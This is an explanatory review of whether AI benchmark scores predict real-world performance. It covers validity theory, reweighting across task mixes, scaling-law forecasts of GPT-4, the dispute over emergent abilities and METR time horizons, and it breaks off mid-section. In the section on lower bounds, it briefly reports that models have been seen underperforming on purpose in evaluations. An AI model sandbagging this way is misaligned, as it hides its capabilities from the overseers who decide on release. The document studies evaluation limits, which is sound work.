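# Can benchmark scores predict what AI systems do beyond the tests?

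## What it means to predict beyond a benchmark's range

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring a system's answers. The score measures how one system did on those tasks under the conditions of the test. Most people who consult it want to know how the system will do on work outside the test, for users who took no part in it, and often in a version that does not exist yet. Psychologists have argued for decades about when a test score supports that kind of prediction, and biologists face a similar problem when they draw conclusions about people from studies of rats.

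Companies and governments rely partly on tests when they decide whether to release a model, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence that more than 100 experts helped to produce. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) described the procedure behind the safety plans of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind at the time: evaluators pick test tasks that stand in for a dangerous activity, and if a model can do them, the company holds it back until it has dealt with the risk. Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act names benchmarks as indicators for sorting models by systemic risk (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025, *Measurement to Meaning*). A hospital that buys the product with the highest score is also predicting, usually without saying so, how the product will perform outside the test.

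Bengio and colleagues write that "performance on pre-deployment tests does not reliably predict real-world utility or risk", a problem they call the "evaluation gap". They trace it to tests that don't measure the ability they are meant to measure, to behaviour in real use that scores do not predict, and to failures that nobody thought to test for. Some predictions can still come true, and whether they do depends mostly on the link between the test and the thing predicted.

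An evaluation's *tested range* is the set of tasks, models, users and conditions it sampled. The *target conditions* are those a prediction is about, and a prediction is an *extrapolation* when its target conditions fall outside the tested range. A system's *capability* is what it can do under stated conditions, as distinct from its score on one set of tasks. In philosophers' terms, capability is a disposition, which a system has whether or not anyone is testing it.

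### From answers to a score

A classic benchmark has four parts, which Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, list as a problem to solve, a dataset in two portions (one for training, one for evaluation), a metric, and a public ranking. In MNIST, an early example, the problem is to name the digit in a small grey image of handwriting, and the metric is the share of correct answers. For a model f and n test items, each with an input xᵢ and a correct answer yᵢ, the error on the test is an average:

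R̂(f) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

A researcher wants to know the expected error, R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], which is the average of ℓ over all the items that the same source could supply. Here ℓ measures how far the model's answer, f(X), is from the correct one, Y.

The test average is a good estimate of the expected error under three conditions. The test items must be independent of the model, so it cannot have been trained on them. They must be independent random draws from a single distribution. And there must be enough of them. If a system's true success rate is 80%, its score has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points on 1,000 such questions and 4 points on 100.

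That argument supports predictions only about more tasks from the same source. Data from the source that supplied the training or test items is *in-distribution*, and data from any other source is *out-of-distribution*. The law of large numbers does not justify predicting out-of-distribution results from in-distribution ones.

It is hard to collect new test data that matches the old, even from the same source. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe an experiment in which Recht and colleagues rebuilt ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, by following the original collection procedure. Well-known models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures. The drop was smaller for newer models, which would not be expected if it came from researchers tuning their models to the old test set over the years. Recht and colleagues therefore attributed it to small differences in how they had gathered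 the pictures. The models kept their ranking on the new pictures and on several other image collections, so the old scores could be used to predict which models would do better, but not their error rates.

The sampling is weaker still with language models. *Position* (Jo and Wilson, 2026) describes writing a test item as two draws, first of a question and then of a wording from all the natural ways to ask it. In practice, benchmark developers choose one wording by hand. The result on item i is then φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + εᵢ, where θᵢ is the ability being measured, s(xᵢ) is a systematic shift due to the wording, and εᵢ is random noise. Current models are sensitive to rephrasing, and while averaging over many items removes the noise, it removes the shift only if the effects of the chosen wordings happen to cancel out.

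Randomly splitting a dataset into training and test sets does not protect against a flaw that runs through the whole dataset. Suppose most X-rays of sick patients came from one hospital whose machine leaves a mark on the film. Both sets contain the mark, and a model that has learned to spot it will pass the test without learning much about disease. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) gives this as a reason why success on held-out data does not by itself establish competence.

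### How the target can differ from the test

Sometimes the prediction is about a different model from the one tested. Developers test an idea on a small model and hope the result will hold for a large one, or they test this year's system to forecast next year's. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) distinguishes transfer across scale, where the small model is a scaled-down variant of the large one, from transfer across families of models. In both cases, the researcher assumes that a change in training has the same effect on both models.

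Tasks beyond a benchmark's range can be longer or harder versions of the tasks in the test, or they can be of a new kind. The further a claim goes beyond what was tested, the weaker the evidence a score gives for it. Salaudeen and colleagues give the example of a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Its success is reasonable evidence that it can also answer textbook questions in linear algebra, but much weaker evidence that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert.

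The number of uses can grow while everything else stays the same. A system that fails once in 100,000 uses has about a 99% chance of completing a 1,000-prompt test without a failure, but over ten million uses it will fail about 100 times. Even if the test prompts were a perfect random sample, the sample would be far too small to reliably detect such a rare failure.

Users make vague requests, ask follow-up questions and express moods, and developers adapt their products to them. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which researchers further trained language models to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the more reliable versions.

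Finally, a model's working environment can differ from its test environment. A deployed model often runs inside a scaffold, a program that lets it use tools and work in steps, whereas many tests give the model multiple-choice questions without one. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that measured safety can differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points between test formats, and that the size of the difference could not be predicted from one format alone.

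### Statistical, causal and mechanistic models

Predicting across any of these gaps requires a scientific model that connects the test to the target. A kettle can illustrate the main kinds of model.

Someone who makes tea for visitors records each day how many cups are on the tray and how long the kettle takes to boil. The two rise together, and a line through the points predicts the boiling time well. The line is a *statistical fit*, a formula chosen because it matches the observations, with no claim about what produces them. If the host one day sets out ten cups for show but only half fills the kettle, the line will predict a boiling time that is much too long.

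A *causal model* specifies which features of the task, system or setting change the outcome, and how. For the kettle, these are the amount of water, its starting temperature and the power setting, so the cups no longer matter. A table of boiling times measured at sea level for different amounts of water will still be inaccurate in the mountains.

A *mechanistic model* is a causal model whose parts are the inner processes that produce the outcome. In a kettle, the heating element supplies energy at a certain rate, and a litre of water needs about 4.19 kilojoules to warm by one degree. Heating it from 20 °C to 100 °C therefore takes 335 kilojoules, or about 168 seconds at 2 kilowatts if no heat escapes. At an altitude of 2,000 metres, water boils near 93 °C, and the same calculation gives about 153 seconds, even though nobody has tested the kettle there. In an AI system, the corresponding parts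 are the internal computations behind its behaviour, and researchers disagree about how often a forecast needs to include them.

These models differ in *invariance*. A relationship is invariant to a particular change in conditions if it stays the same under that change. For example, the relation between the amount of water and its boiling time is invariant to the number of cups but not to altitude. Researchers test for invariance with an *intervention*, a deliberate change to an input, a setting or an internal state. *On the Generalization and Adaption Performance of Causal Models* (2022) gives an example with three variables, in which an experimenter sets one by hand and so breaks its correlation with the variable of interest. A model that relied on the correlation then fails, but one that uses only the causes of the variable of interest still works.

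People use statistical models because they are easier to obtain than causal or mechanistic ones. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) ranks the kinds of model in a table. A statistical model can be learned from data but predicts only under unchanged conditions. Causal and mechanistic models also predict under changed conditions, but the table has a question mark for whether they can be learned from data. *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019) observes that it usually takes an intelligent human to come up with a differential equation, the standard mechanistic model in physics.

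*Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference* (2025) disagrees, arguing that failure under changed conditions is common in statistical practice but not intrinsic to statistics, because a probabilistic model can represent the change explicitly. The dispute is partly about the word "fit". A probability model that specifies what an intervention does already makes a claim about what produces the data, so it is more than a fit in the sense above.

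A good fit also does not show which causal model is right. Mukundan and colleagues show this with hidden variables. Let p(o) be the distribution of everything observable and q(z | o) any assumption about how a hidden factor z is distributed given the observations. Every choice of q yields a joint distribution p(o)q(z | o) that matches the observable data exactly, so more data of the same kind will not show which is right. Their example is an epidemic. With invented numbers, a thousand recorded cases could mean 2,000 infections of which doctors detect half, or 10,000 of which they detect a tenth. If the health service begins to test everybody, the first model predicts 2,000 recorded cases and the second predicts 10,000.

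### When only the mix of tasks changes

One kind of gap has an exact remedy. Suppose that tasks fall into types z, that the system's success rate on each type is the same in the test and in the target, and that only the proportions of the types differ. Then the success rate in the target is

P\*(success) = Σ_z P(success | z) P\*(z),

where P(success | z) comes from the benchmark and P\*(z), the share of each type, from the target.

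A hypothetical system succeeds on 90% of clearly worded tasks and 40% of vague ones. On a benchmark where 80% of the tasks are clear, it scores 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80. In deployment, where only 20% of the tasks are clear, its success rate is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.50, even though its ability has not changed.

The formula is a simple relative of the transport formulas that *External Validity* (2015) derives for carrying causal effects from one population to another. It holds only if the system's success rate on each type of task is the same in the benchmark and in deployment. If users' vague requests are vaguer than the benchmark's, and the system succeeds on 25% of them instead of 40%, the true overall rate is 38% and the reweighted prediction of 50% is wrong. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) draws the corresponding distinction for human populations, which may differ only in age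 or in how one variable depends on another. Depending on the case, the effect may carry over unchanged, need reweighting, or need a more complex adjustment. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) gives a procedure for deciding whether a valid formula exists. The procedure requires a diagram of the causes and of where the two populations may differ, which has to come from knowledge of the subject.

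If the benchmark never sampled a type of task, the formula has no value for the success rate on that type. Suppose a tenth of the requests in deployment contain contradictory instructions, which never appeared in the test, and the rest follow the mix above. The known part contributes 0.9 × 0.50 = 0.45, and the unknown part contributes anything from 0 to 0.10, so the overall success rate is between 45% and 55%. If half of the requests are of a new type, the range is 25% to 75%. Adding more tasks of the old types to the benchmark would barely change the width of that range.

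### The extrapolator's circle

Reweighting requires knowledge of the target, possibly too much. Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, argues that strategies of this kind in economics require so much information about the target population that an investigator could work out the effect there from that information alone. The philosopher Daniel Steel named this difficulty the extrapolator's circle in *Across the Boundaries*, which Trott reviews in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*. Extrapolation is worth doing only when the target is hard to study directly. But trusting it requires knowing that the target resembles the test in the respects that matter, and finding that out seems to require the same knowledge of the target that was missing.

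Steel calls it simple induction to assume that the target resembles what was tested unless there is evidence otherwise. Trott notes the awkward consequence that extrapolation appears better justified when people know less about the target, because they are aware of fewer differences.

Steel's own answer is *comparative process tracing*. The investigator works out the chain of steps from cause to outcome in the system that can be studied, then compares the target with it only at the steps where the two are likely to differ in a way that matters. Late steps are especially useful to compare, because a difference earlier in the chain will often show up there. *Models and mechanisms*, the article that proposes the method, says it must justify extrapolation even when there are relevant differences and information about the target is limited.

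The main example is aflatoxins, mould poisons that cause cancer in rats but apparently not in mice. People exposed to them get liver cancer more often, but this is only a correlation, and nobody may test it by experiment on people. Researchers therefore compared the stages of metabolism to see whether humans are more like rats or mice. The first phase is much the same in all three species. In the second phase, mice detoxify the substance very effectively, but rats and humans do not. The product then binds to DNA and causes a characteristic mutation, which laboratories found both in living rats and in human cells in a dish. Rats were therefore the better guide to the effect in humans. The amount of DNA damage also suggested that the effect in humans is at least as large as in rats, though Trott remarks that a sceptic would want results from rat cells in a dish as well before comparing amounts.

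An equivalent for AI would divide a coding assistant's work into reading the request, finding the relevant file, writing the change and checking it. If a company's requests differ from the benchmark's mainly in being more or less vague, a small sample of how the assistant reads them could be more useful than another thousand benchmark items. The method depends on guessing correctly where the differences lie, and for aflatoxins that guess rested on a great deal of biochemistry. Khosrowi doubts that the method will do much for economics and policy, where such knowledge is rarer. Deployment can also change the target itself, so that a description that was correct beforehand no longer fits. Steel describes an irrigation scheme in a Malaysian village that made a second rice harvest possible each year. It helped everyone at first, but then landowners found that two harvests required machines, and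 the labourers lost wages that the old arrangement had secured.

### Lower bounds without upper bounds

Passing a test is stronger evidence about a system's abilities than failing one. A system that breaks into a practice server has shown that it can break into that server, but a system that fails may lack the ability, or the evaluators may not have known how to get it to work. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations can establish lower bounds on capability but not upper bounds.

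They cite a case involving GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model since surpassed by newer ones. On CyberSecEval 2, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model at first exploited 5% of the buffer overflows, bugs in which data spills past its allotted memory. A project called Naptime then put the same model into a better scaffold, and it exploited 71% of them in a single attempt and all of them when it had several tries.

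The lower bound is narrow because success shows that the system can do the task in that setting, not how often it will succeed elsewhere. Barnett and Thiergart accept that a system that scores 60% on a standard set of security questions will do about as well on further questions from that set, but they don't extend the prediction beyond it. A correct answer may also show only that the model can use a shortcut, rather than that it has the ability being tested. Bengio and colleagues warn that multiple-choice formats allow such shortcuts.

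How much a model's failure on a test proves depends on the claim being made. A buyer who will run the same model in the same scaffold on similar tasks can take its failures at face value, since they are an ordinary sample of how it will perform. It is far harder to show that nobody could get the system to do something dangerous. Barnett and Thiergart allow that evaluators might be able to show this for misuse by people, provided they are better than any attacker at drawing out what a model can do, but think current evaluations fall well short of this. A model may also underperform on purpose, which researchers have seen in experiments. *Declare and Justify*, their other paper of that year, adds that failure at a stand-in task is evidence against a dangerous ability only if anyone with that ability could also do the stand-in task. For future models, Barnett and Thiergart write, developers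 must also assume that some milder ability will appear first, and early enough for a test to catch it. In 2025 several developers released new models with additional safeguards because, as Bengio and colleagues report, their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

### What validity theory asks of a score

Psychologists discuss this problem as one of validity. Freiesleben and Zezulka adopt the view that validity belongs to an interpretation of a score, not to the test itself. They write the structure as M(F) ∧ A → I, meaning that the measurements on a set of models F, together with assumptions A, imply the inference I. Anyone who uses the score should state the inference and its assumptions, collect evidence for and against those assumptions, and narrow the inference to what the evidence supports. For ImageNet, this means keeping the claim that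 model rankings will carry over to image recognition in general but dropping the same claim about error rates, which rise sharply after even small changes to the pictures.

Predicting beyond a benchmark's range gets harder when the score is supposed to measure a quality such as reasoning, which nobody can observe directly. Psychologists call such a quality a construct, and Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, compares three accounts of what it takes to measure one. On the nomological account of Cronbach and Meehl (1955), a construct gets its meaning from a network of lawful relations to other constructs and to observable tasks, and a test is valid if its scores correlate with other measures as the network implies. The inferential account, which Messick proposed and Kane refined, requires only that evidence support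 the interpretation and use of the score. Borsboom's causal account is the most demanding, because it requires that the construct exist and that differences in it cause the differences in scores.

Freiesleben favours the nomological account for language models. He argues that the inferential account gives too little guidance on what "reasoning" means, and that the causal account needs evidence of internal mechanisms that researchers have so far found mainly for narrow behaviours such as addition. He would start from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a well-supported description of how reasoning relates to memory, processing speed and other faculties in humans, but he grants that these relations may not hold in language models. That concession matters a good deal for predicting from scores, because a correlation between two abilities measured in people is itself a statistical fit, and there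 is no reason to expect the same correlation in language models until someone has measured both abilities across many of them.

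## Predicting a large model's scores from smaller models

Researchers have measured how the computation used to train a language model relates to how well it predicts text, and they have done so across many models. Developers rely on this relationship because a large training run costs too much to repeat. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company used it to forecast the performance of GPT-4, its leading model at the time. OpenAI trained a series of much smaller models, fitted curves to their results and extended the curves to GPT-4, which was trained with at least a thousand times more computation than any model in the tested range.

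### A power law for training loss

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a huge body of text. Its loss on a token is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next, and its loss on a text is the average over all the tokens. Researchers measure computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. They commonly approximate the computation in a training run as 6 × N × D FLOP, where N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and D is the number of tokens in the training text.

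OpenAI fitted the formula

L(C) = aC^b + c,

where L is the final loss and C is the training computation. The exponent b is negative, so the first term shrinks as computation grows. The constant c is the loss that would remain however large the model became, since nobody can predict text perfectly.

Suppose, for illustration, that c = 1, b = −0.1, and a model with a ten-thousandth of the planned computation has a loss of 2. Using 10,000 times as much computation multiplies the first term by 10,000^(−0.1), which reduces it from 1 to about 0.40, so the forecast loss for the large model is 1.40. If the true exponent were −0.12, the loss would be 1.33. An error of 0.02 in the exponent therefore changes the forecast by only 0.07, even over four orders of magnitude.

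OpenAI fitted its curve to models that each used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. The company made its prediction shortly after GPT-4's training run began, without looking at partial results, and measured the loss on internal code that it had kept out of the training data. It reports that the curve predicted GPT-4's final loss "with high accuracy" and shows the match in a chart, but gives no figure for the error. It also withheld the model's size, data and training computation, so outsiders can't repeat the fit.

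### Pass rates on a coding test

OpenAI also tried to forecast something closer to a useful ability. HumanEval is a set of programming problems in which a model writes short Python functions. For a set P of these problems, OpenAI found the approximate relation

−E_P[log(pass_rate(C))] = α · C^(−k),

where the left side averages over the problems, and α and k are positive constants. Suppose that small models pass 10% of the time on a typical problem and k is 0.2 (both numbers are invented). Then −ln 0.10 is 2.30, a thousandfold increase in computation multiplies it by 0.25, and the forecast pass rate is about 56%.

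The method works only for problems that every model in the fit solves at least once in many attempts, because a pass rate of zero has no finite logarithm. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. OpenAI registered its predictions before GPT-4 had finished training, using models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computation. It said its prediction for the third-easiest group was very accurate and the others were almost as good, except for the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

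This forecast is one of the few of its kind recorded before the outcome, which makes it better evidence than a curve drawn afterwards. But it covers only one coding test and leaves out the problems that small models hardly ever solve, which matter most to anyone who wants warning of a new ability.

OpenAI itself gives an example of a misleading trend. The Inverse Scaling Prize was a competition to find tasks on which larger models do worse. One task, hindsight neglect, asks whether someone was right to take a bet, given the odds, in cases where a good bet lost or a bad bet won. Accuracy had fallen as models grew, and extrapolating from those scores would have predicted a further fall, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

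### Why loss is easier to extrapolate than a score

Pretraining directly reduces loss, which is graded on every token of a long text and so has little sampling noise. Many benchmarks give credit only for a complete, correct answer. If an answer has ten tokens and a model gets each one right independently with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^10.

| Chance that one token is right | Loss per token | Chance that all ten are right |
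|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 90% |

The loss falls by 0.47 between the first and second rows, and the score rises by 11 points. From the second row to the last, the score rises by almost 80 points, though the loss falls by only 0.21. Someone who saw only the weaker models' scores would have little idea that such a large gain would follow. On a test of 100 questions, a model with p = 0.5 would score exactly zero about nine times out of ten.

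### The dispute over emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. They collected dozens of cases and concluded that extrapolating from the smaller models cannot predict such abilities. On one arithmetic test, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training computation reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, and Google's LaMDA models until about 10²³. On Word in Context, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 did no better than chance at any size. Its developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM later scored above chance with about eight times as much computation and without the changes they had proposed.

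Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the jumps come from how researchers score the answers. In their model, which generalizes the p^10 calculation, per-token loss falls smoothly as models grow, and an all-or-nothing metric makes that smooth change look sudden. They tested this on four GPT-3 models doing two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they scored the same outputs by how many tokens were wrong, the scores improved steadily instead of jumping. With more test questions, they found that even the small models scored above chance, and that accuracy fell with answer length roughly as the formula predicts.

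Schaeffer and his co-authors then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks from many contributors. More than 92% of the abilities that researchers had labelled emergent there appeared under one of two metrics, exact string match and multiple-choice grade, neither of which gives partial credit. This share would mean less if most of the tasks used those two metrics. For LaMDA, the jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared gap between a model's probabilities and the right answer. They also created jumps in image models by choosing a harsh metric. This shows that a metric can produce a jump, but not that it produced every recorded jump.

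Wei and colleagues had already considered part of this explanation. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answer improved while scores were still near chance, but they pointed out that they could not use this to predict the scale at which scores would rise. The p^10 formula would predict that scale if errors were independent, but Schaeffer and colleagues concede that they are not. When p = 0.9, 35% of answers are fully right if errors are independent, 90% if the errors all fall in the same answers, and 0% if every answer contains one error. A forecaster therefore needs to know how errors cluster as well as how common they are.

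Some jumps also remain when the metric changes. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tracked models' scores on two large multiple-choice exams, MMLU and C-Eval, during training. Accuracy, the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score all began to improve only once pretraining loss had dropped below a certain level. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) gives a structural reason why a threshold can be real. It studies an artificial retrieval task that a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, cannot solve at a given difficulty unless it has enough layers. This explanation would let someone predict the threshold from the number of layers, but nobody has such an explanation for most benchmark tasks.

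*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, objects to how the mirage paper counted cases. One of that paper's counts used a score that divides the total change in performance by the typical step between models. Four models with results of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% get 8.5, below the cut-off, although most people would call the last step a jump. The 92% figure is unaffected, because it came from labels researchers assigned by hand.

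### The part played by chance

Nearly all of these curves use one training run at each size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers hundreds of times on addition, changing only the random seed, which sets the model's starting values and the order of its data. They trained the models on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the runs fell into two clusters, depending on whether the model had learned a method that worked for longer numbers. As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result jumped. A researcher with one run at each size could therefore see a smooth curve or a sudden jump, depending on the seeds.

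The two clusters remained when the researchers replaced exact-match accuracy with a continuous measure based on loss, so the metric alone does not explain them. The researchers found the same pattern in a real language model. They reset the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model from Alibaba, 80 times and continued training each resulting model on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. With 5% MMLU in the mixture, most models scored near zero because they had not learned the answer format. With 10%, the models split into two groups, and with more than 20%, they all scored around chance or above. Qwen2.5-1.5B, which is three times larger, reached that level with only 10%.

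These models are small or partly rebuilt because training a frontier model 80 times would cost too much. If large models behave the same way, a forecast for a single run should give the probability of success and the score to expect if the run succeeds.

### Multiple choice and the wrong options

Schaeffer, working with Schoelkopf and other colleagues a year after the mirage paper, found a difficulty that smoother metrics do not remove. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), they studied five families of models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and followed each question through the steps that turn a model's probabilities into a score.

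Suppose a model gives the right answer to a four-option question a probability of 0.4. If the other three options get 0.2 each, the model chooses correctly. If one of them gets 0.6, the model chooses wrongly, even though the right answer still gets 0.4. To forecast accuracy, researchers therefore have to predict how much probability the model gives each wrong option.

For each question, they calculated the correlation between a model's result and its training computation. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the result was the log probability of the right answer. The share fell to 40% when they rescaled the probabilities to cover only the listed options, and fell further when they converted the results to accuracy. Using the Brier score, which had smoothed LaMDA's jumps in the earlier paper, did not restore the correlations,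 so a metric that produces smooth curves does not necessarily make scores easy to predict.

Averaging over many questions doesn't make scores much easier to predict. Shifts in probability between wrong options change the score only when one of those options is close to overtaking the right answer, so the shifts don't cancel out. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest fitting a separate curve to the probability of each wrong option on each question. They found that the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together, but with a spread of several orders of magnitude, and they leave open whether such curves would extrapolate to larger models. Their causal account covers the scoring rule but does little to explain why a model gives a particular wrong answer a high probability.

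### How often the fits hold

Forecasters often work in two steps, from computation to loss and from loss to the score on a task (a "downstream" task, because it comes after pretraining). In the convenient case, the second step follows a curve such as

y = a · exp(c · x) + b,

where y is the score and x measures how badly the model predicts held-out text. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked how common the convenient case is. They took the results of an earlier project by Gadre and colleagues, who had trained models of several sizes on several collections of text and tested them on 46 tasks, and sorted the tasks by the shape of their curves.

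Only 18 of the 46, or 39%, improved in the smooth way that the formula requires. On the other 28, performance got worse with scale, changed direction, was very noisy, showed no trend, or jumped. These were mostly well-known benchmarks, not tasks chosen for being hard to predict. Gadre and colleagues had also found individual tasks hard to predict. They got clearer trends by averaging over dozens of tasks, but an average is of little use to someone who needs a prediction for one task.

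The trends also depended on seemingly harmless choices. To compare models with different training data, researchers must measure their loss on some common text. When that text was C4, a collection of web pages, models trained on RedPajama appeared to improve faster on a conversational question-answering test than models trained on C4 itself. When the common text was computer code, the order reversed. Lourie and colleagues also compared ten tasks that two separate projects had used. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, rose and fell in the first project but followed a clean curve in the second, which used a different number of answer choices and differed in other details. Scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, seemed to have no trend in the second project, but only because that project's models covered too narrow a range of loss.

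The 39% is the share of curves that fit well, and fitting a curve is easier than forecasting a larger model's score. The figure also comes from only one project's models. Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that better techniques may make performance on tasks scale more reliably, just as they made training neural networks more reliable in general.

### Newer methods

Several groups have since reported better results. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) fits a power law directly from training computation to the logarithm of accuracy, without using the loss as an intermediate step. The law works on several popular benchmarks if the ratio of training tokens to parameters stays fixed, and an extended version allows the ratio to vary. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network on the histories of public models instead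 of choosing a formula. The network's average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, against 3.56 for the usual S-shaped curves, and it also worked on families of models that were not in its training data.

Neither approach gets round the problem of small models that score nothing at all. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, make the test easier in measured steps, for instance by showing the model part of a worked solution or by letting a stronger model influence its choice of words. Accuracy climbs smoothly as the help increases, even for models that score near zero without it. They fit a single formula to all the results:

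accuracy = max(F, L + (A − L) · σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃)).

C is the logarithm of training computation (or of model size), H is the amount of help, σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and F, L and A set the floor and the ceiling. One unit of help has the same effect on accuracy as β₂/β₁ units of C, at any accuracy above the floor. Setting H to zero and C to the planned model's value gives the forecast.

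Their best test used Delphi, a series of models that share one training recipe. They used models trained with up to 10²⁰ FLOP to predict how a model trained with 10²³ FLOP would score on GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems. The large model got 25.9% right, and the forecast was within 3 percentage points of that. An ordinary curve through the same small models' scores without hints was 13 points too low, and adding models of up to 10²² FLOP only reduced the error to 12. Across all the model families and tests they compared, the median error was 4.3 points with hints and 21 without. In one family, the ordinary curve gave a forecast of almost 100% for a model that scored 12%, because two small models had scored near zero.

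Chance also affected the Delphi forecasts. Their average error was 3.3 points when van Adrichem and colleagues averaged over several random seeds, and 10.2 points when they used one seed for each model size.

The method needs problems with worked solutions, and only one of the five model families was built as a scaling series. The large models also existed already, so the predictions were made after the fact, whereas OpenAI registered its HumanEval predictions in advance. Giving hints makes the task easier, which yields information that the original scores lack. But the estimate of how much computation a given amount of help can replace is a statistical fit, and it may not hold for models far larger than those in the data.

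### What has to stay the same

OpenAI trained the small models used in its fit with the same methods as GPT-4. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which proposes a research programme for anticipating what AI systems will do, includes forecasts of this kind among its examples and does not require them to model the causes of what they predict. A forecast can succeed without such a model as long as those causes don't change.

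The relationship between pretraining loss and ability seems to depend more on training data than on architecture. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reviews work by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who found that this relationship is invariant, in the sense used earlier, to changes in a model's size, its architecture and the way it splits text into tokens, but not to changes in its pretraining data. This agrees with what Lourie and colleagues saw when they compared collections of text.

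A forecast can also fail because it doesn't account for algorithmic advances. In *Retrospective on 'GPT-4 Predictions' After the Release of GPT-4*, an outside forecaster who had used scaling laws to make predictions about GPT-4 calls this the biggest limitation of the approach and gives the model's ability to take images as input as an example.

The training method has changed most since then. When OpenAI tested GPT-4 on exams, the model did about equally well on multiple-choice questions before and after the further training that turned it into a chat assistant. Its exam results seemed to come mainly from pretraining, so a curve based on pretraining had a fair chance of predicting them. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, and later reasoning models are also trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, to write out long chains of working before they reply. They can use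 more computation on a hard question than on an easy one. The formula L(C) = aC^b + c has no term for the computation used in reinforcement learning or in answering questions, and two models with the same pretraining loss can now differ greatly on a mathematics test.

The cases that Wei and colleagues collected include an early sign of this. Without writing out its working, GPT-3 could add four- and five-digit numbers only at about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. When researchers trained LaMDA models to write out the intermediate steps, doing so began to help with eight-digit addition at about 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly 3,500 times less. The comparison is loose, because the models differed and LaMDA had been trained on the task, but no curve fitted to GPT-3's scores would have suggested that written working could help at such a small scale.

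A developer who changes the method can fit a new curve, and the hinted forecasts also did well on families of models that were trained further after pretraining. But fitting a new curve requires several smaller models made with the new method, so it can't be done before the method is invented. Trends over calendar time reflect a new method only after developers have used it in their models.

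## Predicting success on longer tasks and by future models: METR's time horizons

The best-known trend in AI ability over calendar time comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to complete it. A model's *time horizon* is the task length at which it succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50%. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They found that the best models' horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and they extrapolated the trend to tasks that take a person a month.

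People use time horizons to make two kinds of extrapolation. One estimates how often a model tested on tasks of up to a few hours would complete a 40-hour task. The other estimates the time horizons of future models. The two use different curves, and one can fail without the other, but predicting when AI systems will reliably finish month-long projects requires both.

### From timed tasks to a horizon

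Kwa and colleagues put together 170 tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The 66 shortest take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script. Another 97, mostly from a collection called HCAST, take between a minute and 30 hours. A typical task of about an hour is to work out from examples how data is converted from one format to another, then write a program that does it. The remaining seven are eight-hour research problems in machine learning.

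Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, made timed attempts at most of the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the time their successful attempts took, except for 21 tasks whose length the researchers estimated. Each model made about eight attempts at each task, with access to tools, and the researchers marked every attempt as a success or a failure.

METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results:

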